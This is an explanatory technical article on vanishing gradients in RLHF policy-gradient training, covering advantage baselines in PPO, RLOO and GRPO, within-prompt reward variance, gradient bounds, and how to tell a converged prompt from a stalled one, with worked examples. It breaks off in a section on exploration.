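# Vanishing gradients in RLHF: telling a converged model from one stalled at mediocre reward

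## How policy-gradient fine-tuning learns, and what a flat reward curve can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using scores. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring program rates them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely. Most RLHF optimisers are policy-gradient methods. They use the sampled responses to estimate the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the average score, and take a step in that direction. Sometimes the gradient shrinks to almost nothing, which researchers call a vanishing gradient. The weights then barely move and the average score stays flat, whether it is good or mediocre.

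The *policy* is the language model being trained. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over the texts that could follow, and a *completion* is one full text drawn from that distribution. A prompt's *mean reward* is the average score of the policy's completions for it. The *reward standard deviation* measures how widely those scores spread around the mean, and its square is the *reward variance*.

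### From imitation to reward

The usual pipeline follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained model to imitate good completions, typically written by people. This produces a policy that already answers in roughly the right manner. Developers keep a frozen copy of it, the *reference model*, for later comparison.

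The next requirement is a source of reward. In RLHF this is a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a completion and returns a number. InstructGPT's developers made theirs by removing the final layer of the SFT model and training the rest to output a single score. The training data are comparisons: annotators see two completions of the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then minimises

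$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_+$ the preferred completion, $y_-$ the other one, $r$ the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Only the difference between the two scores enters this loss. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt would leave it unchanged, so a score of 0.4 has no fixed meaning as good or bad. This becomes awkward once a reward curve goes flat.

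For mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers, developers can replace the reward model with a *verifier*, a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs a set of tests. It usually returns 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Researchers call this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it uses the same optimisers.

In the last stage the optimiser raises the reward while holding the policy near its starting point. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, give the objective in the standard form:

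$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of training prompts, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model. The inner expectation is the mean reward of prompt $x$. The second term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a completion's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over completions sampled from the policy. The penalty is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, and $\beta$ controls its strength. Ahmadian and colleagues note that optimising against a reward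 model without this penalty makes the policy's text less coherent. Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that verifier-based training often drops it.

### The advantage, and three ways to compute it

For each sampled completion, a policy-gradient step takes the direction in weight space that makes the completion more probable and multiplies it by the completion's *advantage*. The advantage is the completion's reward minus a *baseline*, which estimates the reward the policy usually gets on that prompt. A reward of 0.7 gives a positive advantage on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.4 and a negative one where it usually gets 0.9. A positive advantage makes the completion more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves its probability unchanged. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the completion doesn't change the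 gradient's average value, but a good baseline makes individual estimates less noisy.

The common algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Suppose the policy attempts one maths problem eight times and succeeds twice.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for reinforcement learning in general. PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come. In language-model training, the value function makes a prediction at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the gap between prediction and outcome gives the token's advantage. If it predicts 0.25 at the start, a correct attempt, with a reward of 1, beats the prediction by 0.75. PPO also clips each update, so there is no gain from moving a probability far in one step.

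REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues recommend for RLHF, needs no value function. It samples several completions per prompt and uses the average reward of the other completions as the baseline for each. Subtracting this baseline gives a correct attempt in the example 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and a wrong one 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now the dominant method for training with verifiers. The completions sampled for one prompt in one step form a *group*. GRPO computes each completion's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the completion's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If correct attempts earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a group with a mean reward of 0.25 has a standard deviation of about 0.43, so correct attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58.

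The algorithms also put the KL penalty in different places. PPO and RLOO usually subtract it from the reward before computing advantages, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. The difference matters when all the completions in a group earn the same reward (a *zero-variance group*). GRPO's formula would then divide zero by zero, and standard implementations set every advantage to zero, a convention that *SCOPE-RL* (2026) states explicitly. Reward then contributes nothing to the update for that group, leaving only the KL term, if the run has one.

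*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains the intuition with eight attempts at a problem like the one above. If all eight fail, the policy has no success to imitate, and if all eight succeed, it has no failure to move away from. At any reward level, the policy learns from a group only when the group's completions receive different rewards.

### What "reward variance" refers to

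That disagreement is the spread of reward across completions of *one prompt*. "Reward variance" can also refer to two other quantities, and anyone who confuses the three when reading training logs will misdiagnose a flat curve.

For the within-prompt spread, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a definition that fits both learned rewards and verifiers:

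$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

with $y$ and $y'$ two independent completions of the same prompt. The right-hand side makes the meaning plain: draw two completions, compare their rewards, and see how far apart they typically lie. A completion that would earn a wonderful reward but that the policy almost never writes adds almost nothing to this number. The scale of the reward matters too. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so "near zero" means small relative to the range of the reward in use, and Razin and colleagues normalise their reward models before comparing them.

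Spread across the prompts in a batch is a different matter. Some prompts are easy and others hard, so their mean rewards differ, and a standard deviation computed over all the rewards in a batch picks up these differences. Take four prompts with four completions each, scored by a verifier:

| Prompt | Rewards | Mean reward | Within-prompt standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
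| B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sixteen rewards together have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest that rewards of 0 and 1 allow. But every group has zero variance, so RLOO and GRPO get no reward signal from the batch. A second batch, in which each prompt gets two right answers and two wrong ones, has the same overall mean and standard deviation, but every group in it is as informative as possible. The batch variance is the sum of the average within-prompt variance and the variance of the prompts' mean rewards, and you can't recover either part from a log that records only the total.

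The remaining quantity is noise in the gradient estimate, meaning how much the computed gradient would change if the trainer drew a fresh set of completions. This is what "variance" most often means in the reinforcement-learning literature. This noise can be large even when the within-prompt spread is zero. If a trainer subtracted the batch average of 0.5 in the table above instead of each prompt's own mean, every completion of prompt A would have an advantage of +0.5 and every completion of prompt B an advantage of −0.5. The weights would move, but the changes would cancel out over repeated draws because all completions of the same prompt have the same reward.

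Policy-gradient training needs gradient noise to be low and rewards to vary enough within each prompt to learn from, but fixing one need not fix the other. Ahmadian and colleagues tested how much reducing gradient noise helps in RLHF by running PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and varying a setting that trades noise for bias. The version with the most noise and the least bias reached the highest reward. They attribute this to pretraining and SFT, which leave the policy with most of its probability on few tokens, so its gradients are already fairly stable when RLHF begins. The result covers only one model and one dataset, but it is a reason not to assume that noisy gradients cause a flat reward curve in RLHF.

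### One flat curve, three explanations

Suppose, then, that the average reward of a run has not moved for several hundred steps, and that someone has checked the right quantity and found the within-prompt spread near zero. (If the spread were wide, the trouble would lie elsewhere, for instance in a learning rate that is too low or a KL penalty that is too strong.) Three prompts from such a run might look like this, with illustrative scores from a reward model:

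| Prompt | What the policy writes | Scores | A better completion would score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At what temperature does water boil at sea level, in Celsius?" | "100 °C", in four slightly different wordings | 0.40, 0.41, 0.41, 0.40 | About 0.41; there is hardly a better answer |
| "Summarise this complaint in one sentence." | Accurate summaries, each five sentences long | 0.41, 0.40, 0.40, 0.41 | 0.80, for a summary of one sentence |
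| "Write a Python function that returns the median of a list." | Two correct functions, and two that fail on lists of even length | 0.41, 0.41, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.41; the correct functions already have it |

The mean is 0.405 and the standard deviation 0.005 in every row.

On the boiling-point prompt, the model has *converged*. Its likely completions are about equally good, and it has little reward left to gain. With a KL penalty, a model can also converge somewhat below the highest available reward, at the point where the penalty for moving further from the reference model would outweigh the extra reward.

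The policy has *stalled* on the complaint prompt. Its likely completions are about equally poor, and it almost never produces the clearly better kind that exists. The *headroom*, the reward of a good completion minus the current mean, is about 0.4. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) expect stalling where training tries to reverse an existing habit of the model, or where the task's text looks unlike the pretraining text. The long-winded summariser is an example of the first case. It has always written five sentences, and while every sample is that long, none earns the higher reward that would move the policy towards brevity.

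The problem with the median prompt is that the reward model gives its completions nearly the same score, even though a programmer would notice at once that they differ in quality. This is an *insensitive reward*. Such a reward can still rank completions correctly. Both correct functions in the table score above both faulty ones, so this reward model would get a perfect score on a benchmark that checks only whether it ranks pairs correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if the gaps between its scores are small enough.

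A verifier makes the reward level easier to interpret, since 1 means a pass and 0 a failure, but the level can still mislead. If every response in a group fails, the policy has probably stalled on that prompt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats all-failed groups as the central difficulty because the policy has yet to produce anything worth reinforcing. The answer key could also be wrong, causing the verifier to reject correct responses. If every response passes, the policy looks converged, but all four median functions would also pass if the test suite contained no list of even length. Most runs will contain a mixture of such prompts, and the curve shows only their average, so the diagnosis has to be made prompt by prompt.

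Mistaking a stalled run for a converged one means shipping a model that could still improve. In the 2023 experiments of Razin and colleagues, reinforcement learning did little for many prompts with low reward and a small reward spread. Supervised fine-tuning raised the reward on the same prompts, which shows that the model could still improve on them even though the reward curve was flat.

The opposite mistake is to keep using compute without getting a learning signal. A zero-variance group takes as much compute to generate and score as any other. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 completions per question with a length limit of 1,024 tokens, so one such group could use about 65,000 tokens and provide no learning signal from the reward. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28–45% of training batches collapsed in this way across five model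 sizes, though its metric counts groups within a batch, so the figure is best read as a share of groups. It also reports that loss and accuracy curves gave no sign of the collapse. Bay and Yearick use the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect.

An insensitive reward can lead to a more expensive error. A team that mistakes the median prompt for a stalled one may pay for good example solutions and fine-tune on them, even though half the policy's functions were already correct. The team should have spent the money on a better test suite or a new reward model.

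## Why equal rewards remove the gradient, whatever their level

When all eight completions sampled for a prompt earn the same reward, RLOO and GRPO give each an advantage of zero, so the reward on that prompt adds nothing to the update. The exact gradient, which requires averaging over every completion the policy might write, also shrinks when the likely completions earn about the same reward, so the small sample is not the only cause. The level of the reward drops out early in the derivation of this result.

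### The gradient for one prompt

Let $V(x)$ stand for the mean reward of prompt $x$:

$$V(x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

Only the probabilities depend on the weights $\theta$. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that makes completion $y$ more probable. The probabilities of all completions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so these directions, averaged over the policy's own completions, cancel to zero. Subtracting the same number from every reward therefore leaves the gradient as it was. The useful number to subtract is the mean:

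$$\nabla V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-V(x))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The difference $r(x,y)-V(x)$ is the completion's advantage, measured against a perfect baseline.

Replacing every reward $r$ with $1-r$ turns the best completions into the worst. Every advantage changes sign, so the gradient reverses direction but keeps the same size. A prompt on which the policy does almost as well as possible can therefore have a gradient as large or as small as one on which it does almost as badly as possible.

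### Two upper limits on its size

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the typical sizes of its two factors. Applied to the last formula, it gives

$$\|\nabla V(x)\|\;\le\; s(x)\cdot\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2},$$

where $s(x)$ is the reward standard deviation of the prompt. The square root measures how strongly the log-probability of a typical completion responds to the weights. It depends on the policy alone and would be the same under any reward. If $s(x)$ is zero, the gradient is exactly zero. If $s(x)$ is small, the gradient is small too, unless the policy is extraordinarily sensitive to its weights.

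How sensitive can it be? At each position the network produces one number per token in its vocabulary, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. When the policy picks a token, the derivative of that token's log-probability is 1 minus its probability for its own logit, and minus the token's probability for every other logit. As a vector, this has length at most 2. The step from logits back to weights goes through the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. Let $J(x)$ be the largest norm this matrix takes at any position of any completion of the prompt, and $L$ the number of tokens in a completion. The log-probability gradient of a whole completion then has length at most $2LJ(x)$, which turns the Cauchy–Schwarz bound into

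$$\|\nabla V(x)\|\le 2\,L\,J(x)\,s(x).$$

In 2023 Razin and colleagues reached a similar limit by a different route. Their Theorem 1 holds for any policy that produces tokens one at a time through a softmax, with rewards between −1 and 1:

$$\|\nabla V(x)\|\le 6\,L\,J(x)\,s(x)^{2/3}.$$

The proof sorts completions by how far their rewards lie from the mean, $V(x)$. A completion is an outlier if its reward differs from $V(x)$ by more than a threshold $c$. By Chebyshev's inequality, outliers have a total probability of at most $s(x)^2/c^2$. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so they differ from the mean by at most 2, and the log-probability gradient is at most $2LJ(x)$. Outliers therefore add at most $4LJ(x)\,s(x)^2/c^2$ to the gradient.

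For the rest of the gradient, the proof replaces each outlier's reward with the mean, so that every reward lies within $c$ of $V(x)$. Because the policy uses a softmax, the derivative for one token's logit equals that token's probability times the change in expected reward when the policy chooses the token. The expectations before and after the choice both lie within $c$ of the mean, so they differ by at most $2c$. Adding up the $L$ positions gives at most $2LJ(x)\,c$. Lowering $c$ tightens this bound but loosens the one on the outlier part, and setting $c=s(x)^{2/3}$ makes both shrink at the same rate. The 4 from the outlier bound and the 2 from this one add up to the 6 in the theorem.

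The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is always the tighter of the two. With rewards between −1 and 1, the standard deviation cannot exceed 1, and a number between 0 and 1 is smaller than its two-thirds power. At a standard deviation of 0.01, Cauchy–Schwarz allows a gradient of up to $0.02\,LJ(x)$, while Theorem 1 allows up to $0.28\,LJ(x)$. The exponent 2/3 comes from splitting the completions at a threshold and is not the rate at which real gradients shrink. The factor $L$ is also larger than necessary. Given the tokens before it, each token's contribution to the log-probability gradient averages to zero, so contributions from different positions partly cancel. Accounting for this replaces $2L$ with $\sqrt{L}$ in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. For a completion of 1,000 tokens, the factor is then about 32 instead of 2,000.

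Neither formula contains the mean reward. Both give only upper bounds on the gradient's size, so a small reward spread guarantees a small gradient, but the gradient can also be small when the spread is large.

Earlier research found that the gradient of a softmax policy vanishes when the policy almost always makes the same choice. Razin and colleagues treat this as a special case of equal rewards, since a policy that always writes the same text always earns the same reward. They consider it a minor worry for language models, which rarely become so predictable. Their condition is much broader, because it also covers completions that differ widely but earn the same reward.

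### Four completions, two opposite situations

Suppose a policy can write only four completions of a prompt, each with its own logit. A, B and C each have probability 0.333, and D has probability 0.001. In the stalled case, A, B and C each earn a reward of 0.2, and D earns 0.9. In the converged case, A, B and C each earn 0.9, and D earns 0.2.

| | Stalled | Converged |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A, B and C | 0.2 | 0.9 |
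| Reward of D | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Mean reward | 0.201 | 0.899 |
| Reward standard deviation | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Gradient on D's logit | +0.0007 | −0.0007 |
| Headroom | about 0.70 | about 0.001 |

For a policy of this kind, the gradient on a completion's logit is its probability times its advantage. In the stalled case, D's gradient is 0.001 × (0.9 − 0.2007), or about 0.0007. D has a large advantage, 0.70, because it is far better than everything else the policy writes, but its probability of 0.001 makes the gradient tiny. In the converged case, the same product is negative. The policy's output is hard to predict here, since it chooses among three completions with equal probability.

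The example also shows how loose the upper bounds can be. The full gradient over all four logits has length 0.0008, while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is 0.018 and the Theorem 1 bound is 0.47. For D's logit alone, though, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is exact, because the reward here depends only on whether the completion is D. The standard deviation of the reward (0.0221) times the typical size of the derivative of the log-probability (0.0316) gives 0.0007. Making D ten times rarer divides the gradient by ten but the standard deviation by only about three, so the gradient shrinks roughly with the square of the standard deviation. This affects how long a stalled prompt takes to recover, which is discussed later.

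The two gradients have opposite signs, so computing them exactly would show which case applies. But a training log usually records the length of the gradient for a whole batch, which discards the sign, and the trainer never computes the exact gradient. In a group of eight completions, the chance that none is D is 0.999^8, or about 99.2%. The rewards are then all 0.2 or all 0.9, and either way the update from that prompt is zero.

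The policy rarely samples D, so most gradient estimates miss it, and even a perfect estimate would be only 0.0007. Scoring thousands of completions per step would solve only the first problem, which is why Razin and colleagues argue that better gradient estimates are unlikely to help such prompts. Extra samples can still be very useful for diagnosis, since a single 0.9 among the 0.2s proves that the prompt has stalled.

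### PPO and the KL penalty

PPO doesn't follow the gradient of the mean reward exactly, because it takes several steps on each batch and clips the ratio of each completion's new probability to its old one to between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. A completion with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds $1+\delta$, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below $1-\delta$.

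Razin and colleagues show that this changes little. Before the first step on a batch, the current policy is the one that wrote the completions, nothing has hit the clipping range, and the PPO gradient equals $\nabla V(x)$. As the policy moves, the two gradients can drift apart, but only by

$$\|\nabla V_{\mathrm{PPO}}(x)-\nabla V(x)\|\le\frac{12\,L\,J(x)}{\delta}\cdot\mathrm{TV}.$$

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities of all completions. The argument counts what clipping removes. Completions outside the permitted range have a total probability of at most $3\,\mathrm{TV}/\delta$, and each could have contributed at most $4LJ(x)$. Combined with Theorem 1, this gives the PPO version of the result:

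$$\|\nabla V_{\mathrm{PPO}}(x)\|\le 6\,L\,J(x)\Big(s(x)^{2/3}+\frac{2}{\delta}\,\mathrm{TV}\Big).$$

A stalled prompt produces almost no movement of its own, so any sizeable TV has to come from the updates for other prompts.

The result assumes that PPO uses the true mean reward of each prompt as its baseline. If the value function's estimate of that mean is wrong, the logged gradient may be nonzero even on a stalled prompt. As with the batch-average baseline described earlier, an error that is the same for every completion only adds noise, which won't lead the policy to D.

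A KL penalty needs a small change of quantity. The 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues extends Theorem 1 to the penalised reward,

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and finds that the gradient of the full objective vanishes when *this* quantity has a small spread. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are the same, the logarithm is zero for every completion, and only the spread of the reward counts. Later the two can part company. A policy that has moved towards high-reward completions pays a larger penalty on exactly those completions, and training settles when the penalty cancels the differences in reward. A run with a strong KL penalty can therefore converge while its raw rewards still vary.

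### Why a bigger step does not help

Adam, the standard optimiser for this kind of training, seems to compensate for small gradients automatically. For each weight, it divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If every gradient were a thousand times smaller, Adam's steps would be about the same.

But Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, after the trainer has added up the contributions of all the prompts. The stalled prompt might share a batch with one on which the policy has two equally likely completions that earn 0.2 and 0.9. The gradient on the better completion's logit is then 0.5 × 0.35, or 0.175, which is 250 times the gradient on D. Where the two prompts share a weight, Adam multiplies both contributions by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 250. Razin and colleagues make this argument, and they used Adam in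 the runs where they saw stalled prompts remain stalled.

The argument depends on prompts sharing weights. If a weight affected only the stalled prompt, Adam would scale its tiny gradient up to a normal step. This exception matters little in practice because nearly every weight in a language model takes part in nearly every prompt. A batch made up entirely of stalled prompts is also an exception, because it has no prompt with a larger gradient to dominate the update. Even then, most groups contribute a gradient of exactly zero, which Adam cannot scale up.

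Raising the learning rate fails for the same reason. The learning rate scales the whole step, so a rate high enough to give D a normal-sized update would move the prompt with the larger gradient 250 times too far. In the 2023 experiments, no higher learning rate achieved a better training reward than the default.

### What GRPO's normalisation changes

GRPO rescales each prompt separately, before the trainer adds up the batch, so the argument against Adam doesn't apply to GRPO. If all the rewards in a group are exactly equal, the advantages are still zero. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) get this result without a special rule, by adding a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to the group's standard deviation before dividing by it.

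Near-ties behave differently from exact ties. Suppose the stalled prompt yields a group with one D and seven ordinary completions. The group mean is 0.2875 and the standard deviation is 0.23, so D gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. D's advantage is the square root of 7, and it would be the same if D earned 0.201 instead of 0.9, provided the difference stayed well above $\epsilon$. Dividing by the standard deviation helps when the difference is real, but it can also amplify meaningless noise in a reward model's scores.

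A group with exactly one D pushes D's logit up by 2.65/8, or 0.33. Such groups make up about 0.8% of the total, so the average push is about 0.0026, nearly four times the 0.0007 from the exact gradient. But GRPO also raises the average push for the prompt that isn't stalled, from 0.175 to about 0.46. That is still about 175 times the push for the stalled prompt, compared with 250 times under the exact gradient.

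Larger groups would help more. With 64 completions per group, the average push on D rises to about 0.008, though each group takes eight times the compute of a group of eight. With unlimited completions, the push would reach 0.032, and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel $s(x)$ from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. GRPO's normalisation could therefore in principle overcome the small exact gradient, but the policy samples a D too rarely for this to happen with small groups. With plain policy gradient, even unlimited sampling leaves the push at 0.0007.

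With a verifier, the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that a completion passes. Kim and colleagues note that the size of the policy gradient scales with this standard deviation. They study problems the model almost always solves, but the formula is symmetric, so the standard deviation is 0.22 at a pass rate of either 95% or 5%. It peaks at 0.5 when the pass rate is 50%. The size of the update on a verifiable problem, with or without normalisation, therefore doesn't show whether the policy's pass rate is above or below 50%.

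The baseline can also come from outside the group. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) describes GRPO as one of a family of methods that compute the advantage as reward minus baseline, divided by a scale. If the baseline comes partly from the rewards of similar prompts in earlier batches, the rewards in a group of eight failures no longer equal it, so the advantages are not zero. But all eight completions get the same advantage, so the update can lower the probability of everything the policy wrote without indicating what it should have written. If the baseline and scale are fixed before the group is sampled, the average update is still the true gradient divided by the scale, and the true gradient is tiny for a stalled prompt.

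### How long a stalled prompt stays stalled

A small gradient at the start of training does not by itself prove that training will be slow. The policy might need only a small nudge to reach a region where the gradient is large. The 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues rules this out for runs in which the average reward variance is low. They measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, in the limit of very small steps, and ask how long the mean reward on a prompt takes to rise by some amount $\Delta$. Without a KL penalty, the answer is at least

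$$t\;\ge\;\frac{1-e^{-\Delta/9}}{8\,L^2J^2}\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[s_0(x)^2\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $s_0(x)^2$ is the reward variance of prompt $x$ under the initial policy, the expectation runs over the training prompts, and $J$ is now the largest Jacobian norm during the whole period. With a KL penalty the numerator changes, but the dependence on the variance stays the same. Dividing the average variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the reward used for training and equally to any other measure of quality.

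For the gradient to grow, the reward spread has to grow, which requires the policy to shift probability between completions with different rewards. Only the gradient drives that shift, and it is small because the spread is small. In the proof, the reward variance $v$ grows at a rate of at most $24L^2J^2\,v^{4/3}$. When $v$ is close to zero, $v^{4/3}$ is even smaller, so the variance cannot grow large before a time of about $1/(8L^2J^2v_0^{1/3})$, where $v_0$ is its starting value. Up to a factor that depends on $\Delta$, this is the minimum time in the theorem.

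The four-completion example shows the same slow start. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, D takes about 1,080 units of time to become as likely as each of the others. Raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.002 takes about 540 of those units. Over that first half, the reward curve would rise by 0.0007, too little to distinguish from flat.

The theorem describes how training time scales but cannot predict how many steps a run will take, because with completions of 1,000 tokens the $L^2$ in the denominator makes the minimum time tiny. A growing Jacobian could in theory make up for low variance, though Razin and colleagues take the strong correlation between variance and reward gain in their experiments as a sign that it doesn't in practice. The bound also uses the *average* variance over the training prompts, so if most prompts have high variance, it does little to rule out rapid change.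 A stalled prompt may well improve because the policy learned something useful from other prompts. For example, a policy that learns to write short summaries of news articles may start writing short summaries of complaints. The gradient bounds only rule out a large gradient from the stalled prompt's own rewards.

### Why imitation is not affected

On the same prompt, supervised fine-tuning minimizes $-\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ for a good completion $y^*$, and the expected gradient need not vanish unless this loss is already close to its minimum. If D is the example to imitate, fine-tuning pushes D's logit up by 1 minus its probability, which is 0.999. Policy gradient pushes it up by only 0.0007, about 1,400 times less, because it weights D by the policy's own probability of writing it, whereas in supervised fine-tuning D comes from the dataset every time.

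Razin and colleagues work out what this means for training time in a simplified setting: a linear model that assigns one of several labels to each input, with inputs that don't interfere with one another. The correct label earns 1 and every other label earns −1. They consider an input that the model gets wrong, with all the wrong labels equally likely, and compute when the correct label first becomes as likely as the others. Writing $s$ for the input's initial reward standard deviation:

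- policy gradient needs time of order $1/s^2$ or more;
- supervised fine-tuning needs time of order $\log(1/s)$ at most.

The square in the policy-gradient result is the same one as in the four-completion example, where the gradient shrank with the square of the standard deviation. The general lower bound on time grows much more slowly, as $s^{-2/3}$ if all prompts have the same standard deviation $s$. Making the standard deviation ten times smaller raises the general bound by a factor of 4.6 and the time in the linear model by a factor of about 100.

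The linear model's equations also fit the four-completion example, with a gap of 0.7 instead of 2 between right and wrong. Policy gradient takes the 1,080 units of time mentioned above, and supervised fine-tuning on D takes 4.6. If D's initial probability is 0.0001 instead of 0.001, policy gradient takes about 10,700 units and supervised fine-tuning takes 6.3.

Razin and colleagues call the setting simplistic. A real language model shares weights between prompts, chooses among vastly more completions than a classifier has labels, and is trained with estimated rather than exact gradients. The comparison also assumes that the correct answer is already available to train on. Supervised fine-tuning is fast because it ignores the reward, and it would raise D's probability just as fast in the converged case, where D is the worst completion available.

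## What stalled and converged prompts look like in real runs

A small reward spread removes the gradient at any reward level, but the theory doesn't establish how often real prompts have a small spread, or at which reward level. Razin and colleagues made the first systematic count in 2023 on GRUE, a public benchmark of seven text-generation datasets for reinforcement learning. Their models, GPT-2 and T5-base, are tiny by today's standards and started directly from pretraining, without the usual SFT stage. The study is still useful because they trained the same models on the same inputs with both reinforcement learning and SFT, so the gains from SFT show where there was room to improve.

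### The GRUE experiments

For each dataset, Razin and colleagues sampled ten completions per input from the pretrained model and computed the mean and standard deviation of their rewards. They then trained the model with PPO or SFT and repeated the measurements on the same inputs. Three datasets contained many inputs with low mean reward and near-zero standard deviation: NarrativeQA (answer a question about a passage), ToTTo (describe a table in one sentence) and, to a lesser degree, CommonGen (write a sentence that uses given words).

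The correlations in the table are between an input's initial reward standard deviation and the absolute change in its mean reward during training. A high value means that mean reward tended to change more for inputs whose rewards varied more at the start.

| Dataset | Mean reward before | After PPO | After SFT | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
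| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| IWSLT 2017 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DailyDialog | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| IMDB | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

NarrativeQA is a clear example of a stall. PPO left the mean training reward at about 0.1, while SFT took the same model to 0.49. Razin and colleagues read the completions and found that the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering the question. Different continuations overlap about equally little with the right answer, so they all earn about the same low reward.

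On IMDB, where the task is to continue a film review and a sentiment classifier supplies the reward, the correlation is even higher, but it is equally high for both methods. Most of the low-spread inputs there had converged. They already had a high reward, so neither PPO nor SFT changed them much. A correlation between spread and improvement can't show by itself whether a dataset has stalled or converged, because low-spread inputs change little under PPO in both cases, so the comparison with SFT is needed to tell them apart.

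A correlation of 0.48 means that the initial spread accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how much inputs changed, and on CommonGen it accounts for about 3%. Ten completions also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the model writes a better kind of answer 1% of the time, ten samples will miss it about nine times out of ten. The pattern still held with NLPO, an adaptation of PPO for text generation, where the correlations on NarrativeQA and ToTTo were 0.42 and 0.48.

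Razin and colleagues also compared whole datasets. They excluded inputs with a mean reward above 0.9, where a small spread does no harm, and took the 10th percentile of the reward standard deviation among the rest. The lower this number was, the further PPO fell behind SFT. The 1st, 5th and 15th percentiles gave a similar trend, although seven datasets are limited evidence for one.

SFT had an advantage in this comparison because the reward on every dataset except IMDB measured how closely a completion matched a reference text, and SFT trains directly on reference texts. This makes it an unfair test of which method is better, but doesn't weaken the finding that the stalled inputs had room for higher reward. PPO also reached higher training rewards than SFT on IWSLT 2017, DailyDialog and IMDB, so it could work well with these models when the rewards varied enough.

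### Ruling out poor exploration

Poor exploration could also explain the GRUE results. PPO samples only a few completions at each step, and if none of them is a good answer, the estimated gradient won't push the model toward one, even if the exact gradient is large. This would affect the same inputs, because when a model rarely writes a better answer to an input, its rewards on that input also vary little.

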